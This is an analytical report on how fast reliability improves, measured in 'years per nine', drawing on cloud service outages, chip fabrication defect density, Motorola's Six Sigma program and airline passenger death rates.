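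DynamoDB was back in just under three hours, but the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost its registrations for many machines, and it tried to re-register so many at once that the attempts expired before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for restoring it. Servers that were already running kept working, so customers' downtime depended on whether they needed to start new ones.

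Google Cloud had failed worldwide that June. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that it had released the new code one region at a time, but that nothing during the release had caused the faulty part to run. On June 12, a policy update with blank fields spread around the world within seconds and crashed the software everywhere. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) gives Google's preliminary figure of three hours for the outage, with most regions recovering after two. The software company GitLab, which relied on Google Cloud, recorded two hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025).

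On November 18, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that helps it recognize bots. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software crashed if it found more than 200. Cloudflare sends a new version to its whole network every few minutes because attackers change tactics quickly, so the bad file spread just as fast. Most traffic recovered after about three hours. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet performance, notes another Cloudflare outage on December 5.

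In 2026, overheating at one Amazon data center in Northern Virginia disrupted trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for more than five hours, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*.

The October power failure in London shows how several layers of protection can fail together. Google's data center had two power feeds, but engineers had disconnected one for repairs when a cable fault cut off the other. The backup generators didn't start because their controller measured the voltage on the supply side of the disconnected feed and registered the building as still having power. A standby controller ran the same logic and failed the same way. The batteries ran out within minutes, and software moved so much work to neighboring data centers that they ran short of capacity.

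The table compares four of these outages with a monthly budget at 99.9%, treating each as complete for the customers it affected.

| Outage | Main disruption | Months of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 3 hours | 4.2 |
| Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025 | 2 hours 52 minutes | 4.0 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 4.4 |
| Google Cloud London, October 2026 | 6 hours 8 minutes | 8.5 |

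None of these would on its own put a customer below 99.9% for the year, which allows 8.8 hours. All would rule out 99.99%.

### AI model services

AI services depend on the same clouds. Haranas reports that a large Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected OpenAI, along with schools, governments and police departments. An AI company can reduce this risk by renting from several clouds, but it must pay for spare capacity and make sure that switching between them works.

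OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so we can't yet compare the uptime of AI chat services over fifteen years. Uptime is also a poor measure of the quality of their work, because an indicator that counts successful responses will count a wrong answer as a success if it is returned promptly.

### Fifteen years of cloud outages

CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages of 2016* (2016) described outages as becoming rarer and shorter as providers gained experience, but more damaging because more people relied on them. Amazon's big outage of April 2011 lasted 47 hours, according to *Are you being served*, compared with 14 and a half hours for the one in October 2025. Two outages are too few to show a trend, and DynamoDB had also failed in the same part of the United States in September 2015, taking other services with it.

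AWS publishes a longer list of reports on its most serious events, with eight for 2011 to 2015, five for 2016 to 2020 and five for 2021 to 2025. Taken literally, a drop from eight to five over a decade is a pace of about 49 years per nine. With so few events, the drop could easily be due to chance, and AWS itself decides which events are serious enough to include.

The list does make it unlikely that AWS added a full nine by this measure. If it had, we would expect about one event in the last five years. Assuming that events occur at random, the chance of five or more would be roughly one in 700.

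AWS also grew enormously over this period, so a steady number of big outages probably means fewer per server or per customer. Growth also made outages harder to prevent, because it created larger systems with more connections between them. Amazon's engineers may have had to keep improving their methods just to stop the number of large outages from rising.

Error budgets explain part of the plateau. When a service does better than its target, its developers can release changes faster, which tends to bring reliability back down. Companies can choose how much routine failure to allow, but they have much less control over rare failures that spread through a whole system, such as when two copies of a program erased a database's address at Amazon or when Google's generators stayed off.

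The evidence therefore fits a rough plateau better than a steady climb, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate the number of years per nine. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, whereas cars have government agencies that investigate their failures. Evidence on cost is weaker still, since even Google's Bigtable comparison doesn't connect the extra spending to a measured gain in nines.

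## Defects in chip fabrication

Almost every defect a chip maker eliminates gives it another chip to sell, whereas a website's users soon stop noticing extra nines. A chip factory, or fab, builds many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts them apart. Each chip cut from the wafer is called a die, and the die yield is the share of dies that work. Fabs also lose whole wafers, when someone drops one or a machine skips a step, and they track those losses separately as line yield.

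Leachman's Berkeley course notes, *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014), define a defect as any physical anomaly that makes a circuit fail, such as a stray particle, a scratch or a pinhole in the insulation. Defect density, the number of defects per square centimeter, is a failure rate with silicon area as the exposure. It allows a fair comparison between fabs that make dice of different sizes, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

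### From defect density to yield

Suppose that defects land at random and that one is enough to ruin a die. A wafer of area W with defect density D has D × W defects, and each has a chance of A/W of landing on a given die of area A. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − A/W)^(D × W). When the wafer is much larger than the die, this is very nearly

yield = exp(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a wafer 30 centimeters across has about 71 defects. Under the Poisson model, a die of one square centimeter on that wafer has a 90% chance of having no defects.

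Real defects tend to cluster. Ten defects in one die ruin only that die, so the same number of defects does less harm when they land close together. The Poisson model therefore underestimates the yield of large dice. B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with this by letting the density vary from place to place. If it ranges from zero to 2D, with values near D the most common, the yield is

yield = ((1 − exp(−A × D)) / (A × D))²

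| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² die, Poisson | 1 cm² die, Murphy | 5 cm² die, Poisson | 5 cm² die, Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 61% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 95% |

When defects are rare, the two models give nearly the same yield, and a tenfold cut in defect density adds almost exactly one nine. The same cut adds less when most dice fail. For example, reducing defect density from 1 to 0.1 per square centimeter lowers the share of bad one-square-centimeter dice from 63% to 9.5%, a gain of 0.8 nines.

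Dice also fail for reasons other than random defects. For example, fabs often struggle to control the thickness of films near the edge of a wafer, so dice there fail in large numbers. Leachman calls such losses systematic. To estimate how much of the loss depends on die size, engineers can treat neighboring dice as pairs and count the pairs in which both dice work. If 81% of single dice work and 73% of pairs have two working dice, doubling the area has multiplied the yield by 0.9, so the random defects in a single die must also multiply its yield by 0.9. Without those defects the yield would be 90%, and the remaining 10% loss is unrelated to die size.

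### How a fab finds its defects

Chip makers call the work of raising yield "yield learning". In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and C. Neil Berglund surveyed fabs at five companies in Asia, Europe and the United States. All five used much the same routine:

1. They scan sample wafers at several points in production, which shows roughly where each defect appeared.
2. They run electrical tests on simple structures printed in the narrow strips between dice.
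3. They test the finished dice and map the failures. Engineers look for patterns such as rings, bull's-eyes and "bananas" along one edge.
4. They lay the maps of visible defects over the maps of dead dice to calculate how often each type of defect kills a die. They also check whether the bad wafers went through the same machine or waited too long between steps.
5. They rank the causes by the yield each one costs, examine some failed dice to confirm the cause, and assign engineers to the worst problems.
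6. They add up all the known losses and compare the sum with the actual loss, to see how much they still can't explain.

The engineers then adjust a machine, a recipe or the mask that carries the circuit pattern, and measure again. The Poisson model makes the ranking easy because the defect densities of separate layers add. If one layer contributes 0.2 defects per square centimeter, halving that density raises the yield of a one-square-centimeter die by about a tenth.

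This routine finds some faults more easily than others. "We work on the problems that we can see," one company said. Particles show up under a microscope, but it is harder to see when a circuit fails because its features are slightly the wrong size. In Leachman's table of eleven products, eight lost more yield to systematic problems than to the steady background of random defects. Four of the five companies found that yield rose when they printed all the critical layers of a wafer with the same machine, but they reported no specific type of failure that this had fixed.

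Many of the faults that engineers discovered late in the life of a process had been there from the start, but engineers could see them only after fixing larger ones.

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improve through deliberate effort rather than as a by-product of making more chips. This finding qualifies the experience curve, which relates failures to accumulated use alone. Making more wafers gives engineers more evidence, but they have to study it to improve yields.

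### Years per nine within one generation

Each generation of chip manufacturing has its own machines, materials and recipes for printing smaller features. Leachman and Berglund measured how fast yield losses fell in three generations, after adjusting every product to a die of half a square centimeter. The last two columns give their monthly rates as years per nine.

| Generation | Average monthly fall in yield loss | Years per nine, average | Years per nine, fastest to slowest product |
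|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nanometers | 4.4% | 4.3 | 2.4 to 12.8 |
| 250 nanometers | 4.0% | 4.7 | 3.9 to 9.6 |
| 180 nanometers | 6.5% | 2.9 | 1.5 to 9.1 |

At these rates, adding a nine would have taken three to five years on average, but few if any of the fabs cut their losses by the full factor of ten. Even mature processes seemed unable to get losses on a half-centimeter die down to 10%, so a fab that began by losing 70% of its dice never reached the 7% needed for a full nine. Meanwhile, the next generation had already begun. The first 250-nanometer wafers started 17 months after the first 350-nanometer ones, and the first 180-nanometer wafers started 25 months after that.

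The survey has some evidence that progress slowed as losses fell. At 350 nanometers, the leading companies took one month to go from losing 50% of dice to losing 40%, ten months to reach 30% and another 28 to reach 20%. At the pace of that last step, adding a nine would take about 13 years. But at 180 nanometers, they passed 30% and 20% in the same month. Each time is for the first company to reach that level, so the times may combine the progress of several fabs. There are also too few of them to establish a rule.

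The difference between two fabs could be larger than the improvement one fab made in several years. Leachman's table of eleven products includes two from the 180-nanometer generation, made by different companies. One had 0.12 random defects per square centimeter and the other had 1.44, a difference of 1.1 nines. Under the Poisson model, those densities give yields of 89% and 24% on a one-square-centimeter die. One company's process may have been more mature than the other's.

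### Starting again

Any move to a new chip generation lowers the initial yield, according to *Yield Enhancement* (2009), part of the ITRS, the chip industry's joint technology roadmap. A new generation brings new materials and new ways of printing circuits, and engineers have to learn how each of them fails.

Smaller features also allow smaller particles to cause defects. The successor to that roadmap, IRDS's *Yield Enhancement* (2023), counts a particle as a potential killer if it is at least half the size of the smallest critical feature. By that rule, a 100-nanometer particle is harmless in a 350-nanometer process but a potential killer in a 180-nanometer one. A fab's defect density could therefore rise even if its air and water stayed as clean as before.

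Hatch and Mowery found that part of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the building where they developed it, so that knowledge is lost when the process moves to the factory. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had a dedicated development site, kept it close to the factory and installed the same equipment in both. Even then, the new process drew engineers away from older ones, which then improved more slowly.

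In Leachman's data, each generation from 500 to 180 nanometers had lower yields than the one before, both at the start of production and at maturity. Yields improved faster at 180 nanometers, but the later processes started too far behind and had too short a life to catch up.

Intel had a particularly bad restart with its 14-nanometer process. Its previous 22-nanometer process had the lowest defect density in the company's history, according to AnandTech's *Intel’s 14nm Technology in Detail*. The 14-nanometer process began with a much lower yield, which fell for several months before engineers brought the defects under control, according to Fox News' *Intel explains rare stumble keeping pace with Moore's Law*. Intel delayed the process by three months. When it reached production in 2014, its yields were still lower than those of the 22-nanometer process at the same age.

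### TSMC's curves

TSMC, the largest company that makes chips to other firms' designs, reports smoother transitions between generations. Its recent generations are named N7, N5, N3 and N2, after nominal sizes in nanometers. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reports that N7 had 0.09 defects per square centimeter three quarters after high-volume production began. In August 2020, N5 had 0.10 to 0.11, and TSMC expected it to fall below 0.10 the following quarter.

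N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same stage. Cutress suggests that printing with extreme ultraviolet light helped, because one such step could replace four older ones, each of which might have added defects. A new generation can therefore start with fewer defects than the last if it simplifies production.

The company's later disclosures are harder to use. At a symposium in April 2025, TSMC showed the defect densities of all four generations from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that N2, then two quarters from mass production, had a lower defect density than the other three had at the same stage, even though it used a new type of transistor. TSMC credited high production volumes and a wide variety of products, which help engineers find and fix problems sooner. But the article gives no absolute values,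 and an AI tool redrew the chart it shows, so taking measurements from the curves would be unwise.

TSMC's N2 process entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025. The company says N2's yield has improved faster than N3's did (TechNode, *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026*, 2026). Nenni (2026), in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*, reports much the same from TSMC's 2026 symposium, and the company's annual report for 2025 mentions "excellent progress" in yield. None of these statements includes a defect density. TSMC presents its curves to customers and investors, whom it wants to impress. A new process can also have fewer defects than the old one had at the same age without ever falling below the old one's current defect density.

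TSMC's N7 and N5 processes both reached roughly 0.1 defects per square centimeter within a year of starting volume production. TSMC printed smaller features in N5 but kept the defect density about the same, so it didn't add a nine.

### Defect density since 1965

*Moore's Law and the race to the bottom* (Hutcheson, 2006) has enough data for a longer, though rough, series. It gives yields for five years between 1965 and 2000, and the sizes and component counts of well-known chips. The table pairs each yield with a chip from about the same date and lists the defects calculated with the Poisson model.

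| Year | Yield | Chip and its area | Defects per cm² | Components per defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 20% | Early integrated circuit, 0.04 cm² | 42 | 37 |
| 1972 | 30% | Intel 4004, 0.18 cm² | 6.7 | 1,900 |
| 1980 | 40% | Intel 8086, 0.72 cm² | 1.3 | 31,000 |
| 1990 | 60% | Intel 486, 1.68 cm² | 0.30 | 2.3 million |
| 2000 | 85% | Pentium 4, 2.43 cm² | 0.07 | 260 million |

The pace depends on whether failures are counted per chip, per unit of area, or per component. Over 35 years, the share of bad chips fell from 80% to 15%, a rate of one nine every 48 years. Defects per square centimeter fell by a factor of about 600, or one nine every 13 years. Defects per component fell by a factor of about seven million, or one nine every five years.

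All three describe the same factories. Chip makers used most of their gains to build bigger chips with more and smaller components, much as developers at Google use a surplus in their error budget to release faster. If Intel had kept making chips the size of the 4004, its yield at the defect density of the year 2000 would have been nearly 99%.

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, because Hutcheson's yields may not be for these chips. The last row's density of 0.07 defects per square centimeter looks too low. At that density, defects would ruin only about 3% of dies with an area of half a square centimeter, whereas Leachman and Berglund's fabs were losing more than 10% to all causes a couple of years later. If the 85% yield in 2000 applied to a chip of one square centimeter, the defect density was 0.16 per square centimeter and the long-run pace was 14 or 15 years per nine.

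TSMC's defect density of 0.09 for N7 extends the series to 2019. With that figure included, defect density fell about 460-fold in 54 years, or one nine every 20 years, with little or no progress after 2000. Much smaller particles counted as defects by then, so fabs had to become much cleaner just to keep defect density from rising.

### The cost of cleaner chips

There is little evidence on cost. ITRS says that inspecting and measuring each new generation properly causes "enormous expenses", but doesn't estimate the cost of a tenfold cut in defects. New fabs have also become far more expensive, but much of that money pays for smaller transistors and more capacity, so we can't work out the cost of an added nine from the cost of a fab.

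There is better evidence that defects have become harder to find. IRDS reports that the particles that can ruin a chip are now much smaller than the best instruments can detect in the ultrapure water that fabs use to rinse wafers. This has been true for nearly a decade, and the gap is growing even though instrument makers have invested in closing it. The particles are also smaller than the pores of the finest filters. Yield learning begins with detecting defects, so engineers increasingly have to infer the ones they can't see from other measurements.

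Each nine also brings a smaller gain than the last. On a die of one square centimeter, cutting defects from 1 to 0.1 per square centimeter gives a fab almost two and a half times as many good chips. The next tenfold cut gives it 9% more, and the one after that 0.9% more. The gains from later nines are larger for large chips. For a die of five square centimeters, going from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the number of good chips by 57%. Nenni reports that TSMC's shipments of chips at least that large are growing strongly, partly because of demand from AI companies, which gives TSMC a new reason to remove defects it could once have tolerated.

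The timing of improvements matters too, because chip prices fall quickly. In Hutcheson's data, a gigabit of memory sold for about $2,900 in 1995 and $147 in 1999, an unusually steep drop. A fab that took those four years to add a nine would have gained most of the extra chips when each was worth a twentieth as much. Manufacturers therefore work hardest on defects in the first months of a generation, and by the time the last defects are worth looking for, many of their engineers have moved on to the next generation.

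## Six Sigma manufacturing: the target and the results

In 1987 Motorola started Six Sigma, a program that set one pace of improvement for everything the company did, including its paperwork. The target was 3.4 defects per million. The same pace applied to chips as to pagers, two-way radios and cellular phones, even though chip makers lose much of their progress each time they start a new generation. IBM, Boeing, Caterpillar and others soon started programs of their own.

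### From sigma to 3.4 per million

Sigma is the symbol for standard deviation, which measures how much results vary around their average. Suppose a machine cuts shafts that should be 10 millimeters across, and the customer accepts anything from 9.94 to 10.06 millimeters. If the diameters average 10 millimeters with a standard deviation of 0.01, each limit is six standard deviations from the average, so this is a six-sigma process.

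Pyzdek explains in *Motorola's Six Sigma Program* that manufacturers traditionally considered a process good enough if three sigma on each side of the mean fitted within the limits. If shaft diameters follow a normal distribution, a three-sigma process makes 2,700 shafts per million outside the limits, and a six-sigma process makes two per billion.

The figure of 3.4 per million comes from assuming that the average drifts by 1.5 sigma. If our machine drifts to 10.015 millimeters, the upper limit is only 4.5 sigma away, and 3.4 shafts per million will be too big. The lower limit is 7.5 sigma away, so almost none will be too small.

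| Sigma level | Defects per million, no drift | Defects per million, 1.5-sigma drift | Nines with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 66,807 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 63 | 6,210 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 233 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

At six sigma, the drift removes more than three nines. The table also shows why the target might have looked achievable. Reducing the scatter by a third takes a process from four sigma to six and, in theory, cuts defects about 1,800-fold.

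Popular comparisons sometimes mix up the two versions. In *Motorola*, a 1995 article in Illinois Issues, Knight says that three sigma would mean at least 54,000 wrong prescriptions a year and six sigma only one in 25 years. Those numbers assume no drift and imply about 20 million prescriptions a year. At 3.4 errors per million, pharmacists would get 68 wrong each year.

### Where the 1.5 comes from

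Motorola used to design its products with a four-sigma margin. According to Quality Digest, the engineer Bill Smith noticed that this let through far too many defects, including hidden ones that caused trouble only later. *The ECCO System*, a dissertation drawing on a May 1991 Motorola briefing, reports that the company's engineers found the average of a batch process shifting by close to 1.5 sigma over time.

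A statistical argument also supports a number near 1.5. Factories often watch for drift by measuring a few parts at a time and raising an alarm if their average strays too far. With samples of four and the customary alarm limit of three standard errors, the process must drift by 1.5 sigma before a sample has an even chance of setting off the alarm. Smaller drifts can go unnoticed for a long time. But a factory that measured nine parts at a time would have an even chance of detecting a drift of 1 sigma, and allowing for that drift would give 0.3 defects per million instead of 3.4.

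Statisticians object that the 1.5-sigma shift is a convention. Motorola's finding concerned batch processes, and there is no general reason why a chemical plant or a billing department should drift by the same number of standard deviations.

The convention also assumes that drift shrinks along with scatter. Suppose our machine starts at four sigma, with a standard deviation of 0.015 millimeters and a drift of 0.0225, and engineers then cut the standard deviation to 0.01. If the drift comes from a worn tool, it may stay at 0.0225 millimeters, which leaves the nearer limit 3.75 sigma from the shifted mean. The machine would then make 88 defects per million, 26 times the six sigma target.

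Motorola's own, less exact definition, quoted in *Six-sigma process quality*, was that a six-sigma process should have no more than "a few parts per million" defective, even with some shift in the average. The simplest way to measure pace is to use the defect counts and ignore sigma levels.

### Counting chances to fail

A defect rate per million needs something to count. Harrington, in *Tenfold Improvement*, explains that when Motorola asked every department to improve tenfold, most of its support staff had never had a standard for acceptable work. The company's answer was to count "error opportunities", meaning every characteristic that the person receiving the work would check. The formula is

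defects per million opportunities = 1,000,000 × defects per unit / opportunities per unit

This lets a company compare radios with invoices, but someone has to decide how many opportunities each one contains. Harrington describes an engineer reviewing a drawing with 100 dimensions. Each has a plus and a minus tolerance, so the drawing counts as 300 opportunities. Suppose that one such drawing in ten contains a single mistake:

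| What counts as an opportunity | Defects per million | Sigma level, with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Each drawing | 100,000 | 2.8 |
| Each dimension | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| Each dimension and each tolerance | 333 | 4.9 |

The most generous count adds two and a half nines without correcting a single drawing.

*Applying Six Sigma*, an article for safety professionals, treats every mile of driving as an opportunity to speed. A six-sigma driver who covers 20,000 miles a year would then speed fewer than four times in 50 years. If each second of driving at 60 miles an hour counted as an opportunity instead, a six-sigma driver could speed 204 times over the same distance.

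Harrington accepts the idea of opportunities but warns against playing games with the numbers. He prefers to count as a customer would, since a phone either works or doesn't. For a product with 1,000 opportunities, each of which fails independently, the two counts give very different results:

| Defects per million opportunities | Products with no defect |
|---|---|
| 6,210 | 0.2% |
| 233 | 79% |
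| 30 | 97% |
| 3.4 | 99.7% |

Six sigma gives 5.5 nines of reliability per opportunity but only 2.5 nines per product. This drop is a good argument for such a strict target, because at four sigma almost every complicated product would need repair.

The number of years per nine stays the same unless the company counts more opportunities for defects over time, which makes its progress look faster than it is.

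### A timetable for nines

Knight traces the program to a 1979 meeting of Motorola's officers, where Art Sundry, a sales manager, said, "Our quality stinks." In 1981 the company set a goal of a tenfold improvement in five years. According to Harrington, a vice president told William Weisz, the chief operating officer, that this was impossible "doing business as they are", and Weisz agreed and said the goal was meant to convey that.

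John Young of Hewlett-Packard had a similar reason for asking his company to cut product failures tenfold by the end of the 1980s. He said that if he had asked only for a halving, nobody would have done anything until 1988.

In January 1987 Motorola adopted a much faster schedule: a tenfold improvement by 1989, at least a hundredfold improvement by 1991, and six sigma by 1992 (Motorola annual report for 1988). *Setting standards for product quality* (Rifkin, 1991) describes the plans that the computer makers IBM and Digital Equipment drew up after visiting Motorola.

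| Company | Plan | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard, 1979 | Tenfold by the end of the 1980s | About 10 |
| Motorola, 1981 | Tenfold in five years | 5 |
| Motorola, 1987 | Tenfold by 1989, a hundredfold by 1991 | 2 |
| IBM, 1991 | Tenfold by the end of 1991, tenfold again by 1993 | About 2 |
| Digital, 1991 | Half the remaining defects every year | 3.3 |

Motorola's last step probably required the fastest improvement. If the company started at four sigma, a hundredfold improvement would have left it with 62 defects per million in 1991. It then had one year to cut them 18-fold, a gain of 1.3 nines. IBM likewise gave itself only until the end of 1994 to reach six sigma. The defense division of Texas Instruments aimed for 1995, according to NIST's *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award 1992 Recipient Texas Instruments Incorporated* (2017).

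### What Motorola achieved

Motorola met its first goal, the tenfold improvement it began pursuing in 1981, according to NIST's *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award 1988 Recipient Motorola Inc* (2017), a profile of the company from the US government's quality award. The profile doesn't give the defect rates.

Motorola fell behind the faster schedule. In January 1991 Richard Buetow, its director of quality, told Rifkin that the company would "be close" to six sigma by 1992. The briefing that May claimed only that Motorola had largely achieved fivefold and tenfold improvements over five years, in a wide variety of areas. In the shareholder letter in its annual report for 1992, Motorola put quality first in its strategy but didn't claim to have reached six sigma. In January 1995 a spokeswoman told Knight that Motorola averaged 30 defects per million, or about 5.5 sigma. Knight wrote that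 the goal had proved more elusive than the company expected.

If Motorola started at four sigma in 1987, it took about three and a half years per nine to reach 30 defects per million. In its own later history, written for Quality magazine around 2002, the company reported that it eliminated 99.7% of defects in production between 1987 and 1999. That is a 333-fold improvement, or 2.5 nines in 12 years, about 4.8 years per nine. Motorola had planned to add a nine every two years but ended up close to the pace of its 1981 program.

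Together, the two accounts suggest that improvement slowed. If defects started at 6,210 per million, removing 99.7% of them would leave about 19 per million in 1999, not much better than 30 per million in 1995. But the starting level is an assumption, and the two figures may not count the same defects.

Some individual processes improved much faster. *The ECCO System* reports that soldering defects were as high as 6,000 per million before 1987, fell to 70 that year, and reached 3.4 by 1990. Motorola therefore added nearly two nines in about a year and then slowed to one nine every 27 months. Schneiderman's soldering team eventually slowed to the same pace. Product design was a major source of defects in both companies. In Motorola's finance department, a team started by an employee, Julie Fenton, reduced invoice errors 70-fold in its first year.

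New management could also reduce defects substantially. A television factory that Motorola sold to the Japanese company Matsushita went from about 125 defects per 100 sets to 25 within 18 months, with the same workforce, according to Process Excellence Network's *Motorola, change and the development of Six Sigma*. The factory improved at a pace of about two years per nine, though its initial defect rate was very high.

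Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves. Rifkin reports that an IBM electronics group showed award examiners a rate of seven defects per million, and that Digital's storage division cut its defects by 60% in a year. Measured defect rates can depend heavily on who does the measuring. An Associated Press story from 2000, reprinted in the University of Waterloo course notes that carry Rifkin's article, reports that US government investigators tested 176 aircraft screws and bolts and found that 27% had incorrect threads. When the manufacturers retested them, only 3% failed, a difference of almost one nine.

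### Whether quality pays for itself

In the classical account of quality costs, a company pays for defects through scrap, repairs and warranty claims, and pays to avoid them through prevention and inspection. As quality improves, the cost of defects falls, but the cost of avoiding them rises ever more steeply near perfection. The total is therefore lowest at some acceptable rate of defects, and a company that reduces defects further spends more than it saves.

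Six Sigma grew out of the opposite view. NC State's *Six Sigma* traces the method's roots to Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality is Free*. Supporters argue that companies underestimate how much they spend on failure. Digital's head of quality told Rifkin that warranty repairs and similar costs generally take 25 cents of every dollar of sales. *Why Six Sigma* describes a hypothetical company that spends $25 million a year on quality, a quarter of its revenue. Cutting that spending by a fifth would raise its operating income by half, though the example leaves out the cost of making the cut.

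The better argument for prevention is that it replaces other work. Buetow pointed out that a factory making few defects doesn't need extra people and equipment to repair them. A design that is easier to solder keeps saving money as long as the product sells, while inspection costs money every day.

Motorola claimed in its annual report for 1991 that it had saved $2.2 billion over five years, including more than $700 million in 1991. The company spent over $70 million on training that year, and about 40% of its training in 1988 was about quality. Training was only part of the cost, because Motorola also redesigned products and automated factories.

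The savings are hard to find in Motorola's profits. They were over $700 million, more than 6% of sales in 1991, yet net earnings were 4.0% of sales that year, down from 4.6% in 1987. The savings may still have been real. Prices in electronics fall quickly, so customers may have received most of the benefit, and Motorola might have done worse without the program. Its accounts aren't enough to tell without a comparison to a similar company that didn't adopt Six Sigma.

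Manufacturing quality also can't make people want a product. After Motorola decided in 2008 to split off its struggling phone business, domain-b's *Motorola and the limits of Six Sigma* (2008) cited the decision in discussing what such programs can't do, but insisted that it didn't mean to debunk them.

There is some evidence that later nines cost more. Motorola's annual spending on training rose from over $45 million in 1988 to over $100 million in 1992, while sales grew by 61%, but nobody has separated out how much of the training money went on reducing defects. Buetow gave stronger evidence when he said, "You can't take an old product and move it to Six Sigma." He said a company had to start with a clean sheet of paper, so the last nines required a new design, while earlier ones could come from running the existing process more carefully.

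The two views of cost may apply to different stages of improvement. Motorola reported that its cost of poor quality per unit fell by more than 84% between 1987 and 1999, while defects fell by 99.7%. Early improvements could easily pay for themselves because there was so much waste to remove. By 1999, less than 16% of the original cost was left, so all further nines together could save less than a fifth as much per unit as Motorola had already saved.

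## Deaths in commercial aviation

About 2.9 passengers died for every million who boarded an airliner between 1968 and 1977. That rate was already slightly lower than Motorola's later target of 3.4 defects per million, and airlines have since added another 1.6 nines of reliability.

These figures come from Arnold Barnett of MIT, who has updated his count of deaths per boarding several times. He wrote the latest version with Jan Reig Torra in 2024, and MIT News' *Study* gives the full series. The series includes deaths from accidents and deliberate attacks, and separately counts deaths from Covid-19 caught on planes. The last two columns below are calculated, using the midpoint of each period as its date.

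| Period | Boardings per death | Nines | Years per nine since the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | 5.5 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 6.1 | 42 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 6.4 | 32 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 6.9 | 21 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 7.1 | 31 |

The death rate fell 39-fold in about 48 years, or one nine every 30 years. Progress was slowest going into the 1990s and fastest going into 2008–2017. The first tenfold reduction took about 32 years, until roughly 2005. The next 0.6 nines took 15 years, or about 25 years per nine, so there is no sign of a slowdown up to 2022.

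### Boardings, flights, hours and miles

Barnett counts boardings because the result answers the question a passenger might ask: with this boarding pass, what are my odds of dying?

Deaths per mile can mislead because most crashes happen near takeoff or landing, so a 4,000-mile flight is not much more dangerous than a 400-mile one. If the two carry equal risk, the longer flight has a tenth of the deaths per mile. Airlines could improve their record per mile just by scheduling longer flights. Deaths per hour can make faster planes look more dangerous than they are. If a jet covers a route in half the time with the same risk per trip, its death rate per hour doubles.

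Fatal accidents per flight are easy to count, but this measure gives a crash that kills one person the same weight as one that kills 300. David Learmount has compiled Flight International's annual safety reviews for 45 years. In *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*, he counts 2,230 deaths in 41 fatal accidents in 1985 and 420 deaths in 11 fatal accidents in 2025. He also says that airlines now carry about four times as many passengers as in 1980, on about three times as many flights. Using those multiples, deaths per passenger fell about 21-fold, or one nine every 30 years, and fatal accidents per flight fell about 11-fold, or one nine every 38 years. Both figures overstate the pace of improvement because they start from 1985, the deadliest year in airline history.

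The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents most large airlines, counts an event as an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the plane's insured value, whichever is lower. It hasn't adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so it now counts some events that would once have been too minor. The rate of all accidents has therefore improved more than IATA's figures show, but the rate of deaths isn't affected.

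### Fifty years behind

Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three tiers by their safety records. From 2018 to 2022, each of the top two tiers had about one death per 80 million boardings. The third tier, which includes all other countries, had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the top tier, or roughly one per 2.2 million.

That gap is nearly 1.6 nines. At the worldwide rate of improvement, the higher-risk countries would take 47 years to close it if the safer countries stopped improving. When Barnett published an earlier version of the study, he similarly told MIT News that the higher-risk countries then had about the risk that the safest countries had 40 to 50 years before.

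The death rate in the third tier of countries fell quickly, from one per 400,000 boardings in 1998–2007 to one per 1.2 million in the following decade, a pace of 21 years per nine. These countries can buy planes and copy procedures that others have developed, so in principle they could improve faster than the leaders.

The rates for the safest countries depend on very few crashes. In five years, the top two tiers had seven fatal accidents, which killed 153 passengers. One China Eastern crash in 2022 killed 123 of them. Without it, the combined death rate would have been a fifth as high.

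### The record for 2025 and 2026

IATA reports a fatality risk of 0.17 per million flights for 2025, up from 0.06 in 2024 and above the five-year average of 0.12. IATA calculates this by adding up the share of people aboard who died in each crash and dividing the total by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one, whether the plane carried 10 people or 300.

With 38.7 million flights in 2025, a risk of 0.17 is equivalent to between six and seven crashes with no survivors, compared with a little over two in 2024. Each additional crash of this kind raises the rate by about 0.026, so the equivalent of four or five more was enough to nearly triple the rate.

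Two accidents caused over 77% of onboard deaths that year, according to IATA. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June, killing 241 people on board, and a regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington in January, killing all 64 on the jet. The two accidents account for only about 30% of the fatality risk, because IATA's calculation doesn't take the size of the plane into account. More than half of the risk came from turboprops, which made fewer than a tenth of the flights.

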